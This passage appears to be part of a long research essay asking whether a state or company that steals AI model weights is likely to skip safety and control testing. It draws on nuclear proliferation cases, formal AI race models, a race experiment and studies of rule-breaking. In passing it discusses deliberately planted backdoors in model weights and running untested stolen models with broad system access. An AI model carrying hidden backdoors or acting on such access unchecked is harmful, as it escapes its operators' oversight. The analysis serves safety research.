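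- Insurance hedging comes with a condition. The state would build a bomb if, for example, an ally stopped protecting it, and it prepares so that it could do this quickly.
- Hard hedging goes nearly all the way. The state may be able to make weapons-grade material and may work on weapon designs, but it stops before building anything. India did this before it decided to build weapons, and Sweden did it before it decided not to.

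States that have decided to build the bomb have other strategies. A sprinter openly tries to get it as fast as possible. A hider puts secrecy ahead of speed, hoping to finish the weapon before the world finds out. In what Narang calls sheltered pursuit, a state builds its bomb while a great power protects it or tolerates its program.

Narang criticises earlier scholars for assuming that any state pursuing nuclear weapons puts speed first. He finds that sprinting is rare, because few states are powerful enough to do it without somebody stopping them. Premise 1 is much the same assumption applied to AI, and his work is a good reason to distrust it. However, hiders are slow because they fear discovery, not because they are undecided or careful. A government that ran a stolen model on a few scattered computers might look like a hedger but actually be a hider going as fast as secrecy allowed.

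#### Iran and Libya

By most accounts, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied European designs for gas centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Khan's network later sold the technology to countries including Iran and Libya, so those countries acquired stolen technology without stealing it themselves.

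According to Narang, Iran acquired centrifuge technology from the network in 1987, during its war with Iraq. American officials worried about Iran's purchases and repeatedly overestimated how quickly it was approaching a bomb. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress that Iran could have a bomb by 2000, and in 1995 American and Israeli officials said it might be less than five years away. Officials based much of this assessment on what they saw Iran buying. Iran formally halted its weapons programme in 2003 without having built a bomb, though related work continued until at least 2009.

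Narang classes Iran as a hider throughout that period. It became a hard hedger only with the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which it accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. So Iran did eventually hedge with stolen technology, but 28 years after getting it and under heavy pressure from abroad. Its slow pace before then isn't good evidence of caution, because Iran was hiding its work.

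Libya approached the network in 1989, three years after American aircraft bombed Tripoli. It ordered centrifuges in 1995, and from 1997 it received 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more. By 2001 it also had a Chinese warhead design and 1.7 tons of uranium gas. Yet it made no progress because it didn't have the engineers to run the machines. Libya offered to give up the programme as early as May 1999, and agreed to do so in December 2003. When the Americans collected the centrifuges, they found them unassembled and inoperative.

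Libya was slow because it was incompetent. It was also a hider in Narang's terms, and an observer who thought it was deliberately holding back would have been wrong. A thief with a stolen AI model is less likely to get stuck this way, because thousands of organisations already run open-weight models and the thief doesn't have to machine precision parts. AI thieves will therefore tend to move faster than Libya did, whatever their intentions.

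Neither case shows that hedging goes with careful practice. Libya never got its centrifuges working well enough to show how carefully it would have run them. The inspectors in Iran were there to check that it wasn't diverting uranium to weapons, not that its plants were safe. Iran also accepted inspection as part of a bargain, so its conduct doesn't show how a hedger behaves when left alone.

Iran's experience does suggest one reason to test a stolen design thoroughly, which is that an adversary with a copy can practice sabotaging it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with Stuxnet, a computer worm that varied the speed of the centrifuges while the control screens showed nothing unusual. It apparently destroyed several thousand machines and, on some estimates, delayed Iran by 18 to 24 months. The Americans had been able to rehearse the attack on centrifuges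 they took from Libya, because Khan had sold Libya and Iran the same model. The developer of a stolen AI model would find this even easier, since it has an exact copy to search for weaknesses. It might also have planted some deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true.

The states that stole nuclear secrets for themselves fit the hedging explanation worse than the buyers do. Pakistan, which benefited directly from Khan's copying, is one of Narang's main examples of sheltered pursuit, a strategy that requires finishing the bomb before the protector changes its mind. The Soviet Union, which also used stolen designs, is one of his sprinters. Two buyers and two thieves are a tiny sample, and Iran and Libya are included because they bought from Khan, not because they represent states in general.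 Still, the four states that stole or bought designs were sprinting, hiding or in sheltered pursuit, and only one of them hedged, late in its program. These cases are evidence against assuming that every thief sprints, but they give little support to the idea that a typical thief is only hedging.

### Two states with the same weights

Suppose two states steal the same model on the same night, using the same software flaw. One stores the weights on a few isolated machines and has a small team study them. The other starts using the model in its AI research within a week.

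The victim's records of the break-in would be identical whether or not the state that stole the model is racing, so the theft has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change an observer's opinion about whether that state is racing. Any evidence that distinguishes the two cases has to come from after the theft.

| What an observer might see later | If the state is storing and studying the model | If the state has put it to work | How this could mislead |
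|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A small cluster cut off from other networks | Large data centres running day and night | The data centres may be running the state's own models |
| People with access | Intelligence analysts and testing specialists | Engineers at national AI companies | The same laboratory may do both jobs |
| What its hackers look for next | Test results, and notes on how the model misbehaved | Training code and plans for the next model | Hackers often take whatever they can reach |
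| Its own AI models | They improve at the usual pace | They improve suddenly | Distillation or an honest discovery could have the same effect |
| Its response to a better model from the victim | It replaces its stored copy, or does nothing | It rushes to steal or match the new one | A state worried about losing its insurance may rush as well |

The victim has the best chance of seeing what the hackers look for next, because some of the evidence will be in its own records. Foreign intelligence services could roughly estimate how much computing power the state is using from its electricity consumption and chip purchases. A sudden improvement in the state's own models would be visible to everybody, but perhaps only after the state had relied on the stolen model for months.

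How soon the state gave the model real work is much better evidence about safety than the theft is. A week is very little time to check how an unfamiliar frontier model behaves when it can write and run code on important systems. The state might reduce the danger by limiting the model to a few offline tasks, but if it gave the model broad access in the first week, it almost certainly skipped control testing that a careful developer would do. An observer could conclude this without knowing anything about the state's character or its reasons for stealing.

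The state that stores the model could be careless in other ways. It might keep the weights on badly protected machines, where a second thief could take them. Its team might study only what the model can do for an attacker, without checking whether it follows instructions reliably.

A state's restraint in storing a model without running it may not last. Narang calls hedging a transitory strategy, though some states hedge indefinitely. A nuclear hedger that changes its mind still has to produce the material and assemble a weapon, which gives its engineers some time to find mistakes. A state with a stored model and enough chips could run it the same day. Unless its team had already done the control testing, a frightened government would be starting an untested model during a crisis.

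## Whether being behind in a race leads developers to cut corners

If a thief is careless because of its position in the race, an observer could predict that from knowing who was behind, and the theft would add little information. Researchers have built formal models of technology races in which taking care slows developers down or reduces performance. In the two most relevant to theft, hostility between rivals adds to the danger. The two differ on what happens when a developer that is behind closes the gap, which is why such a developer would steal an AI model.

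### When the leader always finishes first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* for building AI and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

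Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal:

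*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, and is less careful the closer the runner-up is.

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader's safety level is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The runner-up then steals the leader's model, which cuts the gap to 0.1. If the leader finds out, its safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 per cent. The leader still wins and runs the AI that matters, so the theft has made the race much more dangerous by making the victim careless.

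Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss secret theft, but their rules can be applied to it. A leader unaware of the theft still believes the gap is 0.4 and keeps its safety at 0.5. Because the gap is now 0.1, the thief can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Winning is worth 0.4 to the thief and staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it overtakes the leader.

| Case, with enmity at 0.8 | True gap before safety choices | Who finishes first | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
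|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.4 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft that the leader knows about | 0.1 | Leader | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Theft that the leader doesn't know about | 0.1 | Thief | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |

The secret thief is a little less careful than the leader was before the theft, but far more careful than the leader would be if it knew about the theft. An unsuspecting leader isn't hurrying, so the thief doesn't have to hurry much either. The example shows that a thief's care can depend on how fast it thinks its rival is moving. I wouldn't conclude that victims are better off not knowing, since a real victim that discovers a theft can also improve its security or negotiate.

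If enmity were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the leader would choose full safety with either gap, and a theft the leader knew about would do no harm.

In a different version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and being behind does lead a team to take fewer precautions. A weak team has less to lose from cutting them, because it seldom wins and can cause a disaster only if it wins. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.36 would choose a safety level of 0.2. If it secretly doubled its capability to 0.72 by stealing a model, it would choose 0.4, so the theft would make it more careful, though its safety level would still be below the maximum.

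Theft can also bring a new team into the race. The chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 75 per cent with three when enmity is at its maximum, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities.

### When the laggard can gamble

In a race where chance plays a part, a developer that is behind might win by deploying something before it is ready. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. As a state learns more, it can build more powerful versions and use any given version more safely.

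The leader has less reason to gamble, because it will probably master the technology first if it waits. The laggard's decision is harder, and a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Let *w* be the chance that deploying now wins the race and *d* the chance that it causes a disaster. Count winning as 0, losing as −*e* and a disaster as −1. If the laggard is certain to lose by waiting, then waiting is worth −*e* and gambling is worth −*d* − (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*. Gambling is better when

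*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. A capable laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning will cut corners if enmity is above 0.25, while a weak laggard with a 2 per cent chance will do so only if it is above 0.83. At an enmity of 0.5, then, only the capable laggard cuts corners, though both are behind and hate losing equally. The thresholds would be higher if the laggard had some chance of catching up by waiting.

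The paper likewise concludes that when the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it takes the risk of using the technology while still behind.

The effect of catching up depends on whether the laggard had been gambling or holding back. A laggard that was gambling becomes safer, because it now understands the technology well enough to get the same performance with less risk, say 2 per cent instead of 10, and has a fair chance of winning without rushing. The shared risk therefore falls. But a laggard that was holding back may start deploying once it has caught up. If the leader was already running a 2 per cent risk, two states are now running that risk, and the total could be almost 4 per cent.

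So a theft that closed the gap completely could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the laggard was doing before. But it is doubtful that stealing weights closes the gap in the sense Stafford and colleagues intend. In their model, a state catches up by learning, and what it learns makes its use of the technology safer. A thief gets the performance immediately, but not the developer's notes and experience.

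In the invented example, stealing weights might raise a weak laggard's chance of winning from 2 to 30 per cent and leave its chance of disaster at 10 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, a state that had been holding back would then deploy the model despite the risk. If it had also stolen the developer's test results and notes, it would still deploy the model, but its chance of disaster might fall to 2 per cent. On this reasoning, stealing weights alone could be the most dangerous kind of theft, because it makes a laggard that had given up capable of competing without giving it the information that would reduce the risk.

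I think that overstates the difference somewhat. The thief doesn't know how the model fails, but the weights still carry the effects of the developer's safety training. The thief would be in much more danger if it trained a new model from them.

Giving a laggard better safety knowledge doesn't always help. Stafford and colleagues point to risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. If rivals aren't yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can lead them to start, which cancels some of the benefit and may leave everyone worse off. A cautious thief that reads the developer's reassuring test results might deploy a model it would otherwise have left unused.

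### Why the two models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the team with the better score always wins and the runner-up never gambles. The danger comes from the leader, which cuts its precautions so that the runner-up has no reason to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind is itself a source of danger, because it can deploy first and get lucky.

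The models also treat safety differently. In Armstrong's model, teams give up speed for safety and never learn, so a laggard that catches up only erases the leader's lead. In Stafford's model, states get safer as they learn, so catching up makes the laggard more competent as well as more threatening.

For AI, it seems more realistic to assume that chance and learning play a part. Nobody knows exactly what would count as winning, a developer with a slightly weaker model can still put it to dangerous use before anyone else does, and developers learn from running their models. But Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that a theft can change the victim's behaviour more than the thief's. A company that learns that a foreign government has its best model might release the next one without finishing its tests, while the government could take its time testing the stolen copy.

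Both race models assume that there is one great prize and that everyone wants it. A state that steals an AI model as a hedge isn't trying to win that prize, so neither race model applies to it unless it later decides to compete.

### When rivals learn how close they are

The effect of a theft also depends on who finds out about it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

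Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about capabilities can raise or lower risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since both see little chance of the laggard winning. States that learn they are close reduce safety drastically in order to win. On average, a race in which capabilities are public is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

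The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Emery-Xu and colleagues make an exception for highly decisive races. The race in Armstrong's model is as decisive as possible, since even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

Stealing a model narrows the gap with the leader, and studying it shows the thief how large that gap was. The thief may stop trying to win if it learns that the leader's unreleased models are years ahead of its own and that it lacks the chips to use them well. But if the gap turns out to be a few weeks, the same officials, with the same attitude to risk, might start cancelling tests. The victim similarly revises its view of the gap when it discovers the break-in. Carelessness of this kind depends on a developer's position in the race, so a single intelligence report could start or end it. This extends the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who didn't model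 espionage.

### What newer models assume about followers

Several models from late 2026 include a follower that races, but in some of them racing does not mean neglecting safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that each choose how fast to develop their AI. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as progress in alignment research, rises at a steady pace that neither firm controls. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable of the two AIs is above the threshold, and its likelihood depends on how far above the threshold that AI is.

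In one equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is strictly behind always develops at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Only the more capable firm's AI creates danger in this model, so an honest follower can move as fast as possible without adding any risk. An outsider would be wrong to treat its speed as a sign of carelessness.

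Under these rules, a thief that only ran a copy of the leader's AI would add no risk either, because the most capable AI in the world would be no more capable than before. This follows from the assumption that both firms have the same safety threshold, which rules out the selection argument's claim that the same AI is more dangerous in a thief's hands. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore can't be used to argue that thieves are safe.

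In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level both pause if they are only slightly above the threshold and both race if they are far above it. A theft that produced a tie could therefore lead to either outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government secretly running a stolen model would have such hidden capabilities.

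*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind, and allows the follower to be less safe than the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. Gan derived that percentage by fitting the model to an imagined scenario, not by measuring how much any real country borrows.

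Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In the model, a year of learning at the leader's normal rate cuts the danger from an AI system of given ability to about 36 per cent of what it was. A year at half that rate cuts it only to about 60 per cent, so the follower's AI would be about 1.7 times as dangerous as a leader's AI of the same ability. Because this gap is assumed rather than observed, citing Gan's simulations as evidence that followers are careless would be circular.

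The assumption may still be reasonable. In Gan's basic scenario, the leader's technical advances reach the follower but its safety knowledge doesn't. A thief who has the leader's weights but not its notes is in roughly that position. But real followers can read published safety research and observe the leader's accidents. A good estimate of how quickly followers learn about safety would be more useful here than another simulation.

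A companion paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race in which no company is behind. The AI companies are identical, and each devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety, so they can be reckless only by going too fast. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6 per cent. Companies can therefore be dangerously hasty even when none of them is behind.

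That paper also bears on whether theft could slow a race. Gan shows that if every company published its technical findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Theft would have much the same effect if it were universal and instant, but real theft is neither. Gan notes that even a short delay before publication gives the publisher a head start and restores some of the competition. The paper also leaves out foreign rivals, which are the most likely thieves.

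### An experiment with a race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like the players in these models. It recruited 338 people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

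Unsafe development also paid better in every round, whatever the opponent did. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that there was a 20 per cent chance of stopping at the end of each round. The player who had taken the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

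A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

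Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected general attitudes to risk to predict how people played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the earlier results. Its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time, so risk may have made some difference. But 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of those in the 60 per cent group, and the difference in unsafe play wasn't statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

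To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid either 70 or 2 on a coin flip. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. This result counts against premise 2 of the selection argument, which depends on a general appetite for risk. It doesn't refute the premise, because one choice between small gambles is a crude measure, and a larger body of research examines whether risk attitudes are stable.

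#### What did predict unsafe play

When their planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players copied their opponents. The odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after accounting for the player's own last move and position. The effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which allowed for differences between pairs. Some of the apparent copying may therefore have come from pairs in which both players were bold.

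The evidence on how position affects play is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each extra step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round (*p* = 0.113). After playing unsafe themselves, players tended to be more likely to do so again the further ahead they were. In the simpler analyses, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play, which may be because playing unsafe is how people got ahead.

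The rules of the game also gave players who were behind a reason to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so unsafe moves carried no penalty for a player who went on to lose. A government running an untested model on its own networks doesn't have that protection, because the model could damage those networks whether or not the government caught up with its rival.

The experiment gives modest support to the idea that falling behind makes people less careful, and stronger support to the idea that they respond to a rival's carelessness. The second effect could matter more for theft. A thief that knows the victim skipped its own tests may feel entitled, or forced, to skip them too, while one that finds thorough test results among the stolen files might be more inclined to run its own.

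Several features of the experiment limit how far it applies to AI developers. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so taking it resembles neglecting control testing more than neglecting safeguards that protect other people. Every group faced a rival under the same rules, so the results don't show how people would have played without a race. The players were also individuals deciding within two minutes for a few pounds, with no engineers to object and no regulator to satisfy. Organisations may be more cautious than these players, or less cautious if the people who take the risks don't suffer the consequences.

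Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simple strategies compete and the more successful ones spread. One strategy was to begin with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent's last move. It did well when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, but at 90 per cent a version that began with a safe move did better. They chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the model offers a possible explanation of the results, but its fit to them is not a separate test.

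One finding favours the selection argument. People who played unsafe in the first round, when nobody was behind and no opponent had yet moved, had about a third higher odds of playing unsafe later. After adjusting for later events in the race, the estimate fell to about a quarter and was no longer significant at the usual level (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1). A first move can't be a response to position, so it may reflect something players brought with them. That could be a lasting disposition, but it could also be an expectation that the opponent would play unsafe, or a belief that the risk was worth taking in this particular game. The choice between gambles, which was meant to measure disposition directly, had no predictive value.

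## Whether breaking one kind of rule predicts breaking another

If a thief's carelessness comes from its disposition, an actor willing to steal a model will also ignore safety rules that get in its way. People who break one kind of rule are more likely to break others. How much this tells us about AI depends on which traits the thief has shown, because "reckless" can describe several.

### What "reckless" can mean

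Tolerance of risk to oneself is a willingness to accept some chance of injury, ruin or arrest for some gain. A mountaineer may have a lot of it and never break a law. Indifference to harming others doesn't require this tolerance. A factory owner who dumps waste into a river may be very careful with his own health and money. Disregard for rules is a readiness to ignore inconvenient laws or customs, even when nobody gets hurt, as when a driver runs a red light on an empty road.

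| Trait | How stealing a model might show it | Safety work the thief would then neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of risk to oneself | The thief accepts possible arrest, sanctions or retaliation | Control testing, which chiefly protects the operator |
| Indifference to harm to others | The thief doesn't mind what the developer loses | Misuse safeguards and reporting of incidents |
| Disregard for rules | The thief breaks the law or an employment contract | Tests that the law requires |

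The law requires little safety work on AI, so disregard for rules matters less here than it might seem. Most operators that test a model do so because they want to know how it behaves, and someone with no respect for the law can want to know that too. For example, AI companies that used pirated books could ignore copyright and still test their models.

Risk tolerance is more relevant to control testing, but theft is poor evidence of it if the hackers work from a country that will never extradite them. Indifference to harm is also hard to infer from a theft, because the thief may believe that a rich company loses little when somebody copies a file.

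### Parking and other crimes

Chenery, Henshaw and Pease (1999) suspected that drivers who park illegally in spaces reserved for disabled people were unusually likely to be active criminals. In the second half of 1998, traffic wardens in Huddersfield, a town in northern England, noted cars parked illegally in these spaces and, for each, the nearest legally parked car. The researchers then checked police records for 89 pairs.

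A third of the illegally parked cars had a registered keeper with a criminal record, compared with 3 per cent of the legally parked ones. The police knew or suspected that criminals had used 18 per cent of the illegally parked cars in earlier crimes, and none of the others. The police would have responded immediately to about 21 per cent of the illegally parked cars, for instance because the car was stolen, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

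These differences are large. The odds that the keeper had a record were about 16 times as high for the illegally parked cars. But two thirds of those cars' keepers had no record, so anyone who assumed that a particular keeper was a criminal would usually have been wrong. The keeper also may not have been the driver, and police records cover only people the police have caught.

Among cars parked illegally in disabled spaces, Chenery and colleagues found that 22 per cent warranted police action when the driver could easily have parked legally, compared with five of ten when legal spaces were hard to find. They had expected the opposite. Ten cars are too few for a firm conclusion, but the researchers suggested afterwards that people with something to hide avoid attracting attention unless parking is difficult. If so, these offenders were choosing which rules to break. A thief with a stolen AI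 model could be just as selective, following any rule that helped it stay hidden or kept its systems working.

Very common offences are probably weaker predictors of other offending. Travelwest's *Intelligence-led traffic policing* describes a 2008 police operation on the A23, a road in southern England, aimed at speeding, seat belts and phone use. In 14 days officers issued 939 penalty notices and made 12 arrests for other offences, or about one for every 78 notices. Arrests are a stricter measure than criminal records, and the operation had no comparison group, so the figures are only suggestive. But an offence that most drivers commit can't identify a small criminal minority. If nearly every capable state would steal a frontier model, theft by a state is more like speeding than like parking in a disabled space, and is probably weak evidence that the state would cut safety corners.

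### Infidelity and misconduct at work

In 2015 hackers exposed the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) used the data in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* to test whether people who cheat on their spouses also misbehave at work. They matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to records of professional misconduct.

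| People with a record of misconduct | Comparison group | Share with a paid account |
|---|---|---|
| 960 male Chicago police officers with an upheld complaint or at least five complaints | Officers of similar age and experience in the same districts, with no upheld complaint and at most one in total | 2.9% against 1.3% |
| 1,319 male financial advisers with recorded misconduct in 2015 or 2016 | Male advisers with clean records at the same firms and in the same counties | 3.3% against 1.4% |
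| 613 people whom the US financial regulator sued over alleged white-collar crimes | Financial advisers of the same sex and similar age in the same counties | 4.1% against 2.3% |

The difference in the last row was only marginally significant, though it was clearer when the researchers used senior executives for comparison.

For the police officers, the likelihood ratio is 2.9/1.3, or about 2.2. If theft were equally good evidence of carelessness, it would raise a 50 per cent probability that an actor is careless to 69 per cent.

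Past misconduct of the same kind is a better guide than misconduct of another kind. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as others to commit misconduct, while having a paid Ashley Madison account was associated with roughly double the odds. A company's record of skipping safety tests is therefore a better guide to whether it will skip them in future than a record of theft.

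It is also unclear which of the three traits these people had. Infidelity and fraud both involve deceiving someone who trusts you, whereas skipping control testing doesn't require deceiving anyone and may mainly harm the operator. So the results are better evidence that a thief would lie to a regulator about its tests than that it would skip them. The police data suggest a trait broader than dishonesty, because the link was strongest among officers who faced the most serious complaints, which included violence as well as corruption. That fits indifference to harm, and a thief with that trait would be more likely to drop the safeguards that protect other people.

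### How general an appetite for risk is

Premise 2 of the selection argument depends on people having a general appetite for risk. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked for one in 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each person completed 39 measures in a day. Some were questions about how willing they were to take risks, some were games in which they made risky choices, usually for money, and others were questions about how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things.

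The researchers did find a general factor, a single score for what many of the measures had in common, much like general intelligence. It came from what people said about their own willingness to take risks, and was also related to real activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variance the statistical model could explain. Seven narrower factors captured differences specific to areas such as health, money and traffic. The general factor was also stable, with a reliability of 0.85 among 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

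So premise 2 has some support, at least for individuals, but each measure was a poor predictor of the others. The average correlation was 0.20 between two measures based on what people said about themselves, 0.18 between two reports of risky activities and only 0.08 between two of the games. If two measures correlate at 0.20 and scores on both follow a bell curve, a person in the riskier half on one has a 56 per cent chance of being in the riskier half on the other, compared with 53 per cent at a correlation of 0.08.

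A stable general factor can exist alongside such weak correlations because averaging many measures removes much of what is peculiar to each. If every pair of measures correlates at *r*, then the averages of two separate sets of *k* measures correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.20 and ten measures in each set, the correlation between the two averages is 2/2.8, or 0.71. Someone who has seen a person make ten different kinds of risky decision could therefore predict their average behaviour in ten others fairly well. An observer who knows only that an actor stole a model is predicting one decision from one other, so the relevant correlation is probably closer to 0.20.

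Behavioural tasks are especially weak measures of risk preference. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025) used data on 358 measures and found that results from behavioural tasks were much less stable over time than people's reports about themselves. The 2026 race experiment used a behavioural task, a single choice between gambles, which may be why the result failed to predict who would play unsafe.

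#### Disliking risk and failing to see it

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American undergraduates how likely they would be to take risks in five areas of life: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Few students were consistently bold or cautious across the areas. A student's willingness to cheat in an exam was therefore an unreliable guide to whether the same student would drive home after drinking.

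The researchers also wanted to know why people took more risks in some areas than in others. They used a simple model of choice:

preference for an option = *a* × expected benefit + *b* × perceived risk + *c*

Here *b* is the person's attitude to the risk they perceive, and is negative for someone who dislikes risk. People can differ in *b* or in how risky they think an option is. Weber and colleagues concluded that the differences between areas came mostly from how people judged the risks and benefits, rather than from *b*.

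Suppose that officials in two countries share the same attitudes, with *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0, and rate benefits and risks from 0 to 10. Both see a benefit of 8 and a risk of 3 in stealing a model, which gives +5, so both steal it. Both also rate the time saved by running the model without control testing as a benefit of 4. Officials in one country rate the risk of doing so at 7, which gives −3, so they test first, while those in the other rate it at 1, which gives +3, so they skip the tests. The two governments dislike risk equally and committed the same theft, but they differ on testing because their officials see different levels of risk in skipping it.

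Some research on business supports this distinction. Weber and colleagues cite a study in which entrepreneurs were too optimistic about risks compared with other managers, but didn't like risk more. They also describe evidence that managers see little danger in risks they believe they can control. A hacking unit that has often succeeded may consider theft routine, while engineers at home still consider an unfamiliar model dangerous. If this is right, officials' beliefs about AI should predict how carefully they test models better than their willingness to steal does.

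The students answered questions about imagined choices, and their median age in the first study was 18. The general factor Frey and colleagues found is also a good reason not to treat every area of life as separate.

### From people to companies

If one kind of rule-breaking by an organisation predicts another, the temperament of its leaders may be part of the reason. Griffin and colleagues compared American public companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had a paid account on Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, with companies where neither did. They counted a company as having an infraction in any year affected by a shareholder class action or a misstatement of its accounts. The average risk was 5.6 per cent a year. The risk was another 5.6 percentage points higher for companies with either executive on the site, after allowing for factors such as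 size and profitability. About nine in ten of those companies still had no recorded infraction in a given year.

The researchers found no such link for other top executives. Among financial advisers, too, an individual's own account predicted misconduct, but the share of users at the firm did not. Griffin and colleagues think that leaders who cheat in private may be more willing to allow or encourage cheating at work, though they couldn't rule out that badly behaved companies choose such leaders. An observer therefore learns much more about a company if the chief executive, who can also cancel safety tests, ordered a theft than if a junior engineer took a file to impress his manager.

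Shareholder lawsuits and misstated accounts are financial matters, so these results don't show whether dishonest companies also injure more workers or spill more chemicals, which would be a closer parallel to a company that steals AI models and neglects safety. A good test would compare accidents per hour worked at companies that had stolen trade secrets and at competitors of similar size. Fines would be a worse measure, because regulators may inspect a notorious company more often.

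The comparison has to account for company size because larger companies tend to have more incidents of every kind. If one employee in 10,000 steals a competitor's secret each year, a company with 200,000 employees will have about 20 thefts a year, while one with 2,000 will have about one every five years. The larger company will also have more accidents, even if its staff are just as honest and careful.

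### Huawei

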